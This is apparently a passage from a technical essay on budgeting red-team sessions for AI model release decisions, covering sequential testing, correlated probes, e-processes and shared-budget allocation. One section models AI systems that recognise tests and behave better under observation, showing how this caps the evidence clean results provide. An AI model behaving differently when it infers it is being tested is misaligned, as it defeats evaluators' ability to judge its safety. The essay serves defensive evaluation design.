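A sequence in which each outcome depends only on the previous one is a *Markov chain*, and Chernoff's approach still works when outcomes depend on one another this way. In Nitinawarat and Veeravalli's version, the tester chooses the next experiment using the last outcome as well as the leading hypothesis. The evidence rate is then an average weighted by how often each outcome occurs in the long run. Because that rate is constant, the expected cost is again proportional to ln(1/δ).

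The proof assumes that any outcome can follow any other and that the tester knows all the transition probabilities. A red team that has trouble estimating its average success rates would struggle to meet the second condition. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli leave the case of incomplete knowledge to future work.

### Probes that overlap

Dependence between probe types can make one of them redundant. Suppose a type C session would break every model that a type A session would break. A clean type C session then implies that a type A session would also be clean, so one clean session of each provides only 1.50 nats in favour of H0 over H1, rather than the 0.31 + 1.50 = 1.81 nats they would provide if the two types were independent.

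How much a session adds depends on which sessions came before it. If the team runs type A first, it gets 0.31 nats from type A and 1.20 from type C. If it runs type C first and the session is clean, a type A session is not worth running even if it takes only half an hour. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (2025) notes more generally that costly tests often have highly correlated outcomes, so it can be better to decide with incomplete information than to run them all.

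Successes can overlap too. Three testers who break a model with the same publicly known technique have found one weakness, so counting their results as three independent successes would exaggerate the evidence that the safeguards are generally weak.

### Probes that work only together

Two probes can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose a team asks a model a borderline question twice, once in what looks like a test and once in what looks like ordinary use. Each time, the model is equally likely to answer or refuse, whether it is sound or weak. A sound model always does the same thing in both settings, while a weak one answers in one and refuses in the other. The team therefore can't tell anything about whether the model is sound from one result, but can tell for certain from both.

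Chernoff's rule, applied to the two probes separately, would give each an evidence rate of zero and never choose either. The team can fix this case by defining the pair as a single probe type with the combined cost and four possible outcomes, but it has to know beforehand which probes belong together.

Liang and Mu (2018), in *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps*, show how a tester who always picks the most informative next observation can get permanently stuck. In their example, the tester wants to learn an unknown quantity ω and can choose among three noisy readings:

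- X₁ = ω + noise
- X₂ = 3ω + b + noise
- X₃ = b + noise

Here b is an unknown bias, and the noise has variance 1. For a red team, ω might be the strength of a safeguard, X₁ a direct but weak measurement, X₂ a more sensitive measurement scored by a biased grader, and X₃ a check of the grader.

The difference between X₂ and X₃ measures 3ω without the bias b, and the pair provides 2.25 times as much information about ω as two readings of X₁. But if the tester's initial variance for b is above 8, X₂ alone is less informative about ω than X₁. X₃ alone provides no information about ω. The tester therefore chooses X₁, which leaves the uncertainty about b unchanged, and faces the same choice next time.

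The loss can be arbitrarily large. If X₂ measures 10ω instead of 3ω, the pair is 25 times as informative as two direct readings, but a tester who is uncertain enough about b will still never use the pair.

In Liang and Mu's model, a series of people each care only about their own prediction. Liang and Mu suggest providing free information about the bias, or rewarding people for predictions based on several periods of observation. A red team could similarly use a separate budget for grader checks, or plan several sessions at a time.

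The trap requires redundant sources, and the sources here are redundant because the tester can learn ω from X₁ alone. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2017) shows that choosing one step at a time eventually leads to the best mix of sources if every source is needed to learn ω and all readings are normally distributed. As readings accumulate, the tester's uncertainties about the different sources become nearly independent, so the value of one source depends less on the others.

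This may happen too late to help. Liang and colleagues also prove that choosing the most informative batch of readings each time is optimal from the start if the batches are large enough. For three sources, the sufficient batch size given by their formula is always at least 42, about twice the length of the tests considered here. Smaller batches may work, but the theorem does not cover them.

Two probes can be substitutes at one point in testing and complements at another. *All Substitution Is Local* (2026) argues that the relationship depends on how close the tester's current beliefs are to a point where the decision would change. In the earlier deadline example, the last two sessions were complements, even though they were independent, because it took both to change the verdict. If the running total had been close to zero, either session alone could have changed the verdict.

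### A model that recognises tests

If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, this affects all probe types at once. Kaur describes this case as a bottleneck. If the model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is under test, every outcome depends on the model's safety only through that strategy. By the data processing inequality, all the probes together can then provide no more information about safety than the strategy does.

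Suppose 10% of models with weak safeguards recognise the whole series of tests and behave exactly like sound models throughout. After n clean type C sessions, the odds shift towards H0 by

1 / [0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2/0.9)^n].

Two clean sessions give a factor of 6.9 instead of 20, and three give 9.1. The factor can never exceed 10, whichever probe types the team adds, because at least one weak model in ten passes every probe that a sound model would pass. To clear a model at the 5% error limit, the team would have to be confident that fewer than one weak model in 20 can pass all those probes.

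It matters whether a model recognises the series as a whole or each session separately. If a weak model had an independent 10% chance of recognising each session, type C's success rate would fall from 80% to 73%. Each clean session would still provide 1.20 nats, and three would be enough.

Test recognition mainly weakens clean results as evidence. Successful attacks remain strong evidence in both cases. One type C success multiplies the odds that the model is weak by 7.3, compared with 8 if no model recognised tests.

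Kaur's argument assumes that a single strategy governs all the outcomes, but a real model might recognise some probes and not others. A team could therefore add sessions that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use. More sessions of the types it recognises would not raise the ceiling.

### Searching when flaws are related

Correlation between outcomes also changes the search for a flaw. In the earlier search example, the team used the index and ran four type A sessions before the first type B session. If type A sessions have a correlation of 0.2, each failure makes another more likely, and the team should switch to type B after three.

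Weitzman's rule for opening boxes can miss the best policy when their contents are correlated, because opening one box may be worthwhile for what it reveals about the others. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where the contents of the first few boxes encode the location of the one good box. Someone who knows the code can find that box almost immediately, but no one could learn an arbitrary code from a reasonable number of past examples.

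Even someone who knows exactly how probe outcomes are related may be unable to calculate the best testing policy. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2021) shows that getting close to the best policy is essentially as hard as the well-known problem of identifying one of m equally likely possibilities with as few tests as possible. The paper's fast methods guarantee only that the cost stays within some multiple of the best policy's cost, and that multiple grows roughly with the logarithm of m. With only a few probe types and hypotheses, a computer can still solve the problem exactly.

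A simple repair is to recalculate the index after each failure. Suppose a model is equally likely to be any of ten kinds, and a team has three possible sessions of equal length. Session P finds a flaw in five of the ten kinds, Q in four of those same five, and R in three others. Based on success rates alone, the team would run P, then Q, then R. But if P fails, Q has no chance of success and R has a 60% chance. Running P and then R finds the same flaws in 1.5 sessions on average instead of 2.

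*Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) proves that the expected cost of this approach is at most 4.428 times that of the best plan with a fixed order. This bound is for the version in which the tester updates only on the fact that the search has not yet stopped. Updating on the exact contents of each box has a weaker guarantee, a factor of 5.828, though it may do better in a particular case.

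Neither guarantee would reassure a team with little time. If the best fixed-order search took 20 hours, the first guarantee would allow up to 89. It also applies only when the goal is to minimise the combined cost of the search and the chosen option. The previous section's search for severe flaws instead maximised the value of the best finding minus the hours spent. Chawla and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for that goal, no efficient method can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the best, even when the best is chosen only from plans that fix in advance which boxes to open.

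### Making the shared factor part of the hypothesis

If the team can name the shared factor, it can restore conditional independence by adding the factor to the hypotheses. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) gives a medical example. A doctor wants to choose a treatment, and several conditions call for the same one. Test results are independent given the patient's condition, but not given only the right treatment. The doctor should therefore reason about conditions, even though the decision is about treatment.

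The two testers in the earlier type B example break a model with weak agentic safeguards 80% and 40% of the time, and each breaks a sound one 10% of the time. If one of them runs four clean sessions but the team does not know which tester it was, using the average rate of 60% gives an odds shift of 26 towards H0. The correct figure is 10, because a weak model is much more likely to get through four sessions with the weaker tester.

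The team can split H2 into two hypotheses, one for each tester. A clean session provides 1.50 nats of evidence against the first and 0.41 against the second, so rejecting both takes eight clean sessions, or 16 hours. If the team treats the two testers as equally likely, it can average over them and stop after six clean sessions. The 5% error limit then holds on average but not for the weaker tester alone.

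In Huang's version of the planning problem, the team needs evidence only against hypotheses that would lead to a different verdict, so it doesn't have to identify the tester even though the hypotheses are split by tester. If the model is weak, the team can ignore the difference between "weak with the stronger tester" and "weak with the weaker tester". The linear program has no solution when the available probes are inadequate, as they would be if the weaker tester broke weak and sound models equally often. No number of that person's sessions could then distinguish a weak model from a sound one.

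Chen and colleagues developed ECED, a method for choosing the next test with these larger sets of hypotheses. It extends the EC² rule, which cuts the connections between possibilities that lead to different decisions. To handle noisy outcomes, ECED reduces each connection's weight according to how probable the outcome was, then subtracts the reduction that comes from unpredictability alone, so that a test with no information scores zero. Without that subtraction, a coin toss looks more useful than a perfectly reliable test in one of their examples, because an unpredictable outcome has a low probability under every hypothesis.

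ECED has a guarantee on the number of tests, but only if each test has two outcomes and is equally noisy under every hypothesis. The running example doesn't satisfy the second condition, because Type A's less likely outcome occurs 5% of the time under H0 and 30% under H1. Adding factors also quickly increases the number of combined hypotheses. With three model states and five testers who might each be strong or weak, there are already 96.

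### Error limits without a full model of dependence

An *e-process* can keep the chance of a false rejection within the error limit δ when the team can't describe the dependence in detail. It is a nonnegative running score that starts at 1. If the hypothesis the team hopes to reject is true, the expected score after the next session must never exceed the current score, whatever has happened so far. The chance that the score ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, so if the team rejects the hypothesis only when the score reaches 1/δ, it can stop whenever it likes and stay within the limit.

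To test whether a model is weak in conversation, a team could multiply the score by 0.95/0.70 = 1.36 after each clean type A session and by 0.05/0.30 = 0.17 after each success. This score is Wald's likelihood ratio. Its error limit holds as long as every session with a weak model has at least a 30% chance of success given all the earlier results. The sessions can otherwise depend on one another in any way.

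A shared factor violates the condition. In the beta-binomial example, after ten clean sessions on a weak model, the chance of success in the eleventh is only 9%. A team can deal with this by updating the score once per tester. In the same example, a new tester has a 70% chance of at least one success in five sessions on a weak model. If that chance is the same whatever earlier testers found, a clean set of five sessions multiplies the score by about 2.8, and three clean sets bring it to 22.

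*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) uses a block-aware e-process to decide when to stop paying for model queries in an evaluation of how AI models read stock charts. The same idea suits red-teaming, where a block could be a tester or a campaign. But an e-process doesn't make evidence accumulate faster, and the team still needs a credible minimum success rate for each block.

### Finding dependence in session records

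To choose among these repairs, a team needs to know how strongly its probe outcomes depend on one another. Published results are of little help. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from frontier developers and found that none reported this dependence.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Testers sampled five responses per prompt, and in one of the four cases about half of the responses were bad. The model card doesn't give the total number of bad responses, so readers can't calculate the share of responses that were bad or the correlation between responses to the same prompt.

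A team can look for a shared factor by checking whether results vary more between testers than chance would explain. Suppose many testers each run five type A sessions on a model known to be weak in conversation. If the sessions are independent, 17% of testers should have no successes, compared with 30% if each tester's sessions have a correlation of 0.2. The team can also shuffle the outcomes among the testers many times and see how often the shuffled results vary as much between testers as the real ones.

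The order of the sessions helps distinguish permanent from temporary dependence. If a tester's first result predicts the fifth as well as it predicts the second, a shared factor is the likely explanation. If it predicts only the second, a Markov chain may be a better model. The team can find overlap between probe types by comparing how often both succeed on the same model with how often they would if they were independent.

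All of these comparisons should use models in a known state. If the records mix sound and weak models, successes will cluster on the weak ones even when the sessions are independent given the model's state.

A *hierarchical model* can combine these records by estimating the average success rate and how much it varies between testers, models and probe types. A tester with few recorded sessions gets an estimate close to the group average, and one with many gets an estimate closer to their own results. The beta-binomial model is a simple example with one level of variation.

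Such a model needs many testers, and adding sessions from the same few people helps much less. With ten testers and five sessions each, the standard error for a true correlation of 0.2 would be about 0.15, by the usual approximation for normally distributed outcomes. The data could not rule out either 0.05 or 0.3, and between those values the number of clean sessions needed from one tester ranges from 14 to 244.

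Rotating testers makes uncertainty about the correlation less important. If five testers run three clean type A sessions each, the odds shift by a factor of 75 if the correlation is 0.05 and 26 if it is 0.3. Either shift is enough to meet the 5% error limit. The same 15 clean sessions from a single tester would shift the odds by a factor of 27 or 4.1, respectively, so the verdict would depend on a correlation that the team can't measure well.

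## Sharing one budget among several decisions

The plans so far assign all the expert hours to one model. Red teams often have several models, risk areas or safeguards waiting for the same experts. Operations researchers call such problems *weakly coupled*, because the decisions affect one another only through the shared budget. Plans that are good for each model alone can still be poor overall, if the last few hours on one model would have been more useful on another.

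### A common price for an hour

The standard method is to put one price on an hour and apply it to every decision. Let R_i(u) be the expected loss from decision i after u hours of testing, and let λ be the price. The team then does the following:

1. Guess a value for λ.
2. For each decision separately, find the number of hours u that minimises R_i(u) + λu.
3. Add up the hours. If the total is over budget, raise λ. If it is under budget, lower λ. Repeat until the hours fit.

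This method is called Lagrangian relaxation. If some price λ makes the hours add up exactly to the budget, no other fixed split can do better. Any other split of the same hours has the same total charge for hours at that price, so if its total loss were lower, step 2 would have picked its allocation for at least one decision. The final λ is the shadow price of the budget, or how much one more hour would reduce the total loss.

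For sequential tests, step 2 searches for a testing policy, and u is the average number of hours that policy uses. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) gives the general formula, in which the result at a given price is the value of the budget at that price plus the sum of the values of separate problems, one for each decision. Ten decisions with 100 possible states each have 10²⁰ joint states, too many to calculate, but using a price splits the calculation into ten separate problems with 100 states each.

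The separate solutions always give an optimistic bound on what the team can achieve, because they keep to the budget only on average. The gap between a real plan and this bound depends on the number of decisions.

### Four releases and eight hours

Suppose four models each have a 10% chance of weak agentic safeguards. The only probe is the two-hour agentic session (type B), which succeeds 60% of the time against a weak model and 10% of the time against a sound one. Releasing a weak model and delaying a sound one each incur a loss of 1. Without testing, the team would release all four, with an expected loss of 0.4.

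The team has eight hours, enough for one session per model. That plan has no value because the team would release every model whatever the result. A success raises the probability that a model is weak from 10% to 40%, still below the 50% needed to withhold it, and a clean session lowers the probability to 5%.

Two sessions on one model can change the decision, because two successes raise the probability that the model is weak to 80%. The probability that a model is weak and both sessions succeed is 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, and the probability that it is sound and both succeed is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Delaying the model after two successes therefore cuts the expected loss by 0.036 − 0.009 = 0.027. Running two sessions on each of two models cuts the expected loss by 0.054.

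The team does better if it runs a second session only after a first success. Let V(n) be the expected saving with n sessions left and untested models available. The first session succeeds 15% of the time, and a follow-up is then worth 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18. So

V(n) = 0.85 V(n − 1) + 0.15 [0.18 + V(n − 2)],

with V(0) = V(1) = 0. This gives 0.027 for two sessions, 0.050 for three and 0.074 for four.

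| Plan for eight hours | Cut in expected loss |
|---|---|
| One session on each of four models | 0 |
| Four sessions on one model | 0.044 |
| Two sessions on each of two models | 0.054 |
| A new model each time, with one follow-up after a success | 0.074 |
| A new model each time until a success, then every remaining session on that model | 0.084 |

The best possible plan reaches about 0.085. The one-follow-up plan doesn't need all eight hours. In 87% of cases, its last session would be a first session on a new model, which can't change anything. If the team skips that session, the plan takes 6.3 hours on average.

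### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The first session in the example is worth nothing and the second is worth 0.027, so the value of testing rises faster at first than the hours do. Economists call this a *non-concavity* in the value of information, which Radner and Stiglitz pointed out in 1984. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gives a simple explanation. With a finite number of actions, each action is best for a whole range of beliefs. If the team starts well inside such a range, evidence that moves its beliefs only slightly doesn't change its action, and so has no value.

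The result surprised many economists, who expect the first units of most goods to be worth the most. *Expanding Multi-Market Monopoly and Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2021) quotes Chade and Schlee (2002): "Why should information exhibit increasing marginal returns over some range?"

Whitmeyer shows that whether a small amount of information has value depends on how the decision-maker measures and chooses information. If the amount is the average distance that a test moves beliefs, and the decision-maker can pick the best test of each size, the value is concave in the amount and even the smallest amount is worth something. In the proof, the decision-maker runs a strong test with a small probability instead of a weak test for certain. In the example, tossing a coin and running two sessions on heads takes one session on average and saves 0.0135, whereas a single certain session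 saves nothing. If the information is instead as unhelpful as possible for its size, small amounts are almost always worthless.

A red team can apply this by testing some models thoroughly and not testing others. Spreading hours thinly across all the models is the plan most likely to suffer from non-concavity, because the first few hours on a model may add little value.

A session with no value on its own can still be a necessary first step. *All Substitution Is Local* proves that if none of a session's outcomes could change the decision, running it never lowers the expected value of another session and may raise it. In the paper's example, a first source is worth nothing alone but raises the value of a second from 0.068 to 0.085 by helping to rule out one of three possible states. A greedy rule would therefore never start testing the four models.

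### When the price doesn't fit the budget

Non-concavity also causes trouble for the common price. The next table shows what a fixed number of sessions saves on one model.

| Sessions | Cut in expected loss | Cut per session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.0135 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.0132 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 0.0110 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.0121 |

At any price above 0.0135 per session, the best number of sessions is zero for every model. Just below that price, it is at least two for every model, which takes at least 16 hours in total. Neither case uses exactly eight hours. At 0.0135, zero and two sessions are equally good for each model, so the best fixed plan for eight hours is to run two sessions on two of the models and none on the others.

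Wei (2014) ran into the same problem in *Adaptive Sensing Resource Allocation Over Multiple Hypothesis Tests*. When the search for a penalty on resource use did not settle on one that met the budget, Wei scaled all the allocations up or down to fit. Wei reports that the resulting loss appears insignificant when there are many tests. With four models, the loss can be total, because scaling two sessions per model down to the budget gives one session per model, which is worth nothing.

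Even choosing between equally good options fails if the budget is an odd number of sessions. With three sessions, the saving estimated from the price is 3 × 0.0135 = 0.0405, but the best fixed plan saves 0.0396. With only one session, the estimate is 0.0135, but the true saving is zero. The shortfall comes from a single model that gets only some of the sessions it needs, so it would hardly matter in a queue of 100 models.

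Allowing the team to adapt raises both figures. If the team had to stay within eight hours only on average, the best policy would save about 0.13, compared with 0.085 under a strict eight-hour limit. The policy that saves 0.13 sometimes tests one model many times, and a strict limit would cut that testing short.

*Asymptotically Optimal Policies for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that its policies close this gap as the number of decisions and the budget grow in proportion, because chance differences between decisions average out. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) proves a related result for problems with a deadline. It also cites work showing that a linear-programming version gives tighter bounds than the Lagrangian one but takes more computing. However, *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* discusses an example in which the Lagrangian bound is arbitrarily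 far from the best achievable value. A developer with three or four release decisions a year is also far from the large-scale case that the theorems cover.

### Whittle's index

The mathematician Peter Whittle used the common price to derive a rule for choosing which decision gets the next session. For each decision, the team calculates the highest price at which another session would still be worthwhile. This number is *Whittle's index*, and the team runs its next session on the decision with the highest index. The indexes in the example are as follows.

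| Results so far on a model | Highest worthwhile price per session |
|---|---|
| One success | 0.18 |
| One success, then one clean session | 0.076 |
| Two successes | 0.058 |
| No sessions | 0.0325 |

After a clean first session, a model ranks below the untested ones, so the rule moves to a new model after each clean session and stays with a model after a success. This is the plan that saved 0.084. The rule falls just short of the best plan because it does not depend on how many sessions remain.

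The team can also use the index to decide whether testing is worth the experts' time. A two-hour session on an untested model is worthwhile only if 0.0325 times the loss from a wrong decision, measured in expert hours, is more than two hours. The loss must therefore be at least 62 expert hours before the team should test any of the four models.

Whittle designed the index for problems where a process can change while nobody works on it. This fits a red team's queue, since a developer may patch one model while the experts test another. The team would then have to recalculate the patched model's index before comparing it with the rest.

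### Testing in two or three stages

Recalculating after every session may be impractical for a team that assigns experts a week at a time. Wei's study suggests that such a team can review its plans much less often. Wei simulated 10,000 tests sharing one budget. Each test had a noisy measurement that averaged zero if there was nothing to find and about one if there was something. Spending more of the budget on a test made its measurement more precise. The aim was to minimise the expected number of wrong verdicts.

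Wei's method gave every test the same share of the budget in the first stage. After each stage, it calculated the best split of the remaining budget as if no more results would come in, spent only part of the budget that way, and saved the rest for the next stage. When half of the tests had something to find, using two stages instead of one cut errors by up to a factor of five, and a third stage helped further. When only 1% had something to find, older methods with at least six stages did about as well as Wei's with four, and two stages gave most of the benefit.

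The same approach works on the four models if the team has 16 hours. The best fixed plan, two sessions per model, cuts the expected loss by 0.108. A two-stage plan runs one session on each model, then divides the remaining four sessions among the models where the first session succeeded. If none succeeded, all four go to one model. This plan cuts the expected loss by 0.170, over 50% more than the fixed plan, and requires only one review of the results, between the two stages.

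Wei's tests differ from red-team sessions in ways that favour the method. The program could give a test any amount of the budget, however small, and chance averaged out over 10,000 tests. The two-stage result for four models is encouraging because it involves whole sessions and very few decisions, as red-teaming does.

### Using a cheap score to assign expensive tests

A team with many risk areas could run an automated test on all of them and use the scores to decide where to send its experts. *Active Hypothesis Testing under Computational Budgets* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2025) presents a method for this. It sets each area's probability of expert testing in proportion to how promising its automated score looks, then uses those probabilities to randomly draw exactly the planned number of areas.

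The sampling is easy to do by hand. Suppose a team has enough expert hours to test two of six areas, and the areas' probabilities of being tested are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to two. The team divides a line of length two into segments with these lengths, one for each area. It marks a random point between zero and one, and a second point one unit further along. Experts test the two areas whose segments contain the marks. A separate weighted coin toss for each area would give the same probabilities but could select all six areas or none.

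The method also gives every area a valid *e-value*, a score whose average is at most one if the hypothesis that the team hopes to reject is true. If h is the probability of testing an area and E is the e-value from the expert test, the default final score is

0.5 E/h if the team tests the area, and 0.5/(1 − h) if it doesn't.

The result remains valid even if the cheap score is badly wrong, because that score affects only which areas get tested and how the method scales their scores.

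In a simulation with 10,000 hypotheses and 500 expensive tests, this method made more true discoveries per test than random selection or an earlier method that could not guarantee it would stay within budget. Kuang and colleagues also applied it to about 9.6 million genetic variants, using results for high blood pressure to decide which ones to check for a link with heart attacks. They then used it to choose 100 of 500 heart-attack patients for an expensive diagnosis of chronic heart failure, based on a language model's guesses about who had the condition. In both applications, the method made the most discoveries per test, though testing everything found more in total. The researchers did not show that the assumptions behind their error guarantee held in either application.

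A red team would have to choose carefully which hypothesis to try to reject. If it tries to reject "this area is sound", the method sensibly sends experts to the areas that look weak, but the guarantee limits only false alarms. If it tries to reject "this area is weak", the guarantee limits how often weak areas are wrongly cleared, but the method sends experts to the areas that already look sound.

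The default scores can also produce a verdict without a test. An area that has a 97.5% chance of selection but is not selected gets a score of 0.5/0.025 = 20, enough to reject a single hypothesis at the 5% error limit. This is statistically valid because it happens so rarely, but few people would accept a safety verdict reached without a test. The team can prevent it by giving untested areas a score of zero and tested ones a score of E/h.

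### Sessions that inform several decisions

Two releases may depend on the same safeguards, for example when a company offers one model both in its own app and to business customers. A session then provides evidence for both decisions. If the safeguards are either weak for both releases or sound for both, two sessions in the four-model example would save 0.054 instead of 0.027. One session would still save nothing. The two decisions now need one joint calculation, so we can no longer use the price to handle each separately.

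Calibration is the clearest case of shared work, because later tests can reuse the success rates it measures. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) works out how to split a budget between cheap automated scores and the expensive expert labels used to check them. The best ratio of expert labels to scores per system grows with the square root of the number of systems that share the labels. A team that calibrates once for four models should therefore collect twice as many expert labels, for the same number of scores per model, as a team that calibrates for one.

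Results on one model may also help predict results on another. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses earlier evaluations to estimate how easily similar models can be jailbroken, and applies the method to 79 models from 24 providers. Such estimates could replace the 10% starting probability in the example with a different figure for each model. If a prediction raised one model's probability to 20%, one successful session would then raise it to 60%, which is enough to change the decision.

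### Decisions that arrive over time

Many teams don't know which models will be in the queue next month. The index rule in the example never returns to a model after moving on, so it would work equally well if the four models arrived one at a time, provided that the team knew how valuable its hours would be later. If those hours would be worth more on future models than today's index, the team should save them.

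*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents PROBE, a method for tasks that arrive in a stream. Before an AI agent starts each task, PROBE predicts an upper limit on the number of steps until success. Checking and improving these limits requires observing some tasks for that many steps, but the budget caps the average number of steps per task. The work follows Feldman and Romano's *How many iterations to jailbreak?* (2026), on dynamic budgets for multi-turn evaluations (DAPRO).

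PROBE sets a probability of running each task up to the predicted limit, and otherwise skips it. If a task that had a 25% chance of being run exceeds its limit, PROBE counts it four times to make up for similar tasks that it skipped. Unused budget carries forward to later tasks, but PROBE can't spend future budget early, which would be a drawback for a red team whose most dangerous model arrived first.

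The researchers tested PROBE on software engineering, document search and instruction following, aiming for 90% of tasks to finish within their limits. It came closer to this target than a simpler calibrated method, which set limits unnecessarily high. The budget guarantee applies to expected spending, though the paper also describes a version with a strict limit. The accuracy guarantee holds on average over the whole stream, not for any particular task.

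Treating every case alike can waste most of a shared budget. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) estimates how many answers a model gives to a prompt before an unsafe one. It first considers a simple plan that draws the number of samples from the same distribution for every prompt. This plan rarely draws enough samples for the prompts that take longest to produce an unsafe answer, so its estimates for them depend on a few heavily weighted results. The paper's preferred method adapts the sampling to each prompt. A red team that gave every model the same two days would have a similar problem with the most robust models.

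### Unequal stakes

In Wei's formula, the parameter c is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad (c = 1), the team in the four-model example delays a release once a weakness is more likely than not. In general, it should delay once the probability of a weakness passes 1/(1 + c). One success raises that probability to 40%, so a single session can change the decision if c is above 1.5.

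Suppose that missing a weakness carries a loss of 3 for one of the four models and 1 for the others, and every false alarm carries a loss of 1. One session on the high-stakes model saves 0.06 × 3 − 0.09 = 0.09, more than the best fixed plan saved in total when the stakes were equal. Four sessions on it save 0.199, compared with 0.130 for one session on it and three on another model. The best fixed plan therefore gives all the hours to the high-stakes model, although missing a weakness there is only three times as bad.

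Higher stakes do not always call for more testing. If a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm (c > 9), the team would delay the model even without a test. One clean session could reverse that decision if c is below about 20. Above that, one session again can't change the decision, and the team would need more clean results before releasing the model.

### Limiting errors across decisions

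The four-model example minimises expected loss but sets no error limit. Even the best use of eight hours leaves an expected loss of about 0.32. A team that wants a 5% error limit on each model needs about 44 hours if the models are sound, or about 11 hours per model.

With a separate 5% limit for each of four models, the chance of at least one error can still exceed 5%, as it did with repeated rounds of patching. If all four models are weak and their tests are independent, the chance of clearing at least one is up to 19%. Dividing the 5% limit by four raises the threshold from 3.00 to 4.38 nats and the total from 44 to 64 hours. The overall chance of error then stays within 5% even if the tests share a factor such as a tester's skill, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

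The shares need not be equal. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026), which divides one error limit among the steps of a search for an answer, argues that equal shares waste error allowance on easy early cases and leave too little for hard later ones. Under the long-run formula, the expected red-team hours for decision i are a_i ln(1/δ_i), where a_i is the number of hours per nat. The total is smallest when each δ_i is proportional to a_i.

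For example, suppose one decision takes two hours per nat and another takes 18, and their error limits must add up to 5%. With 2.5% each, the tests take about 74 hours. With 0.5% for the easy decision and 4.5% for the hard one, they take about 66 hours. The saving comes from tolerating more error on the model that is harder to judge, so the team should check that a mistake there would not do more damage.

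When the number of decisions isn't fixed in advance, their shares must never add up to more than the overall limit, δ. One option is to give the kth decision a limit of δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ at 5%, the tenth decision then needs 7.70 nats of evidence, compared with 5.30 if the team had known there would be ten decisions and split δ equally. This gap grows with the number of decisions, so a team may prefer to set a new limit each year and report that it does.

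A looser alternative, used by Kuang and colleagues, is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of wrong verdicts among the cleared models. With e-values, a team can clear k of m models and keep this rate at or below 5% if each of the k scores at least 20m/k. With four models, the team can clear all four if each scores at least 20, the same threshold as in four separate tests. If it clears only one, that model needs a score of at least 80.

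This suits genetic studies, where a few false leads among many good ones do little harm. It is less suitable for releases, because adding several models that are easy to clear lowers the evidence the team needs to clear a doubtful one, without making the doubtful one any safer.

### Guaranteeing each decision a minimum

A plan that minimises total loss may leave some models untested. In the eight-hour example, the adaptive plans never run a useful session on the fourth model. That model's developer or a regulator might reasonably object that the team approved it on a 10% guess.

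Some methods optimize the worst case instead of the total. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) divides a fixed number of AI-judge queries among items to minimize the largest error in any item's score. Its algorithm estimates how much each item's scores vary and gives more queries to the items whose scores vary most. On a public dataset, its largest error was much smaller than that of equal division. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) studies a version in which the judges also differ in price and reliability.

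Estimating every model's success rate equally precisely can require a very different division of sessions than keeping total loss low. Suppose sessions succeed 50% of the time on one model and 5% on another. Yes-or-no outcomes vary most at 50%, so estimating both rates equally precisely would take 84% of the sessions on the first model. But if the team already plans to delay that model whatever its exact rate, it gains nothing from those sessions.

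A minimum number of hours per model is easier to explain, but it has to be large enough to change a decision. In the example, one session per model would look fair but use the whole budget for no benefit. With 16 hours, the same minimum gives up much less, because the two-stage plan already starts with one session on every model and still has four left to follow up any successes.
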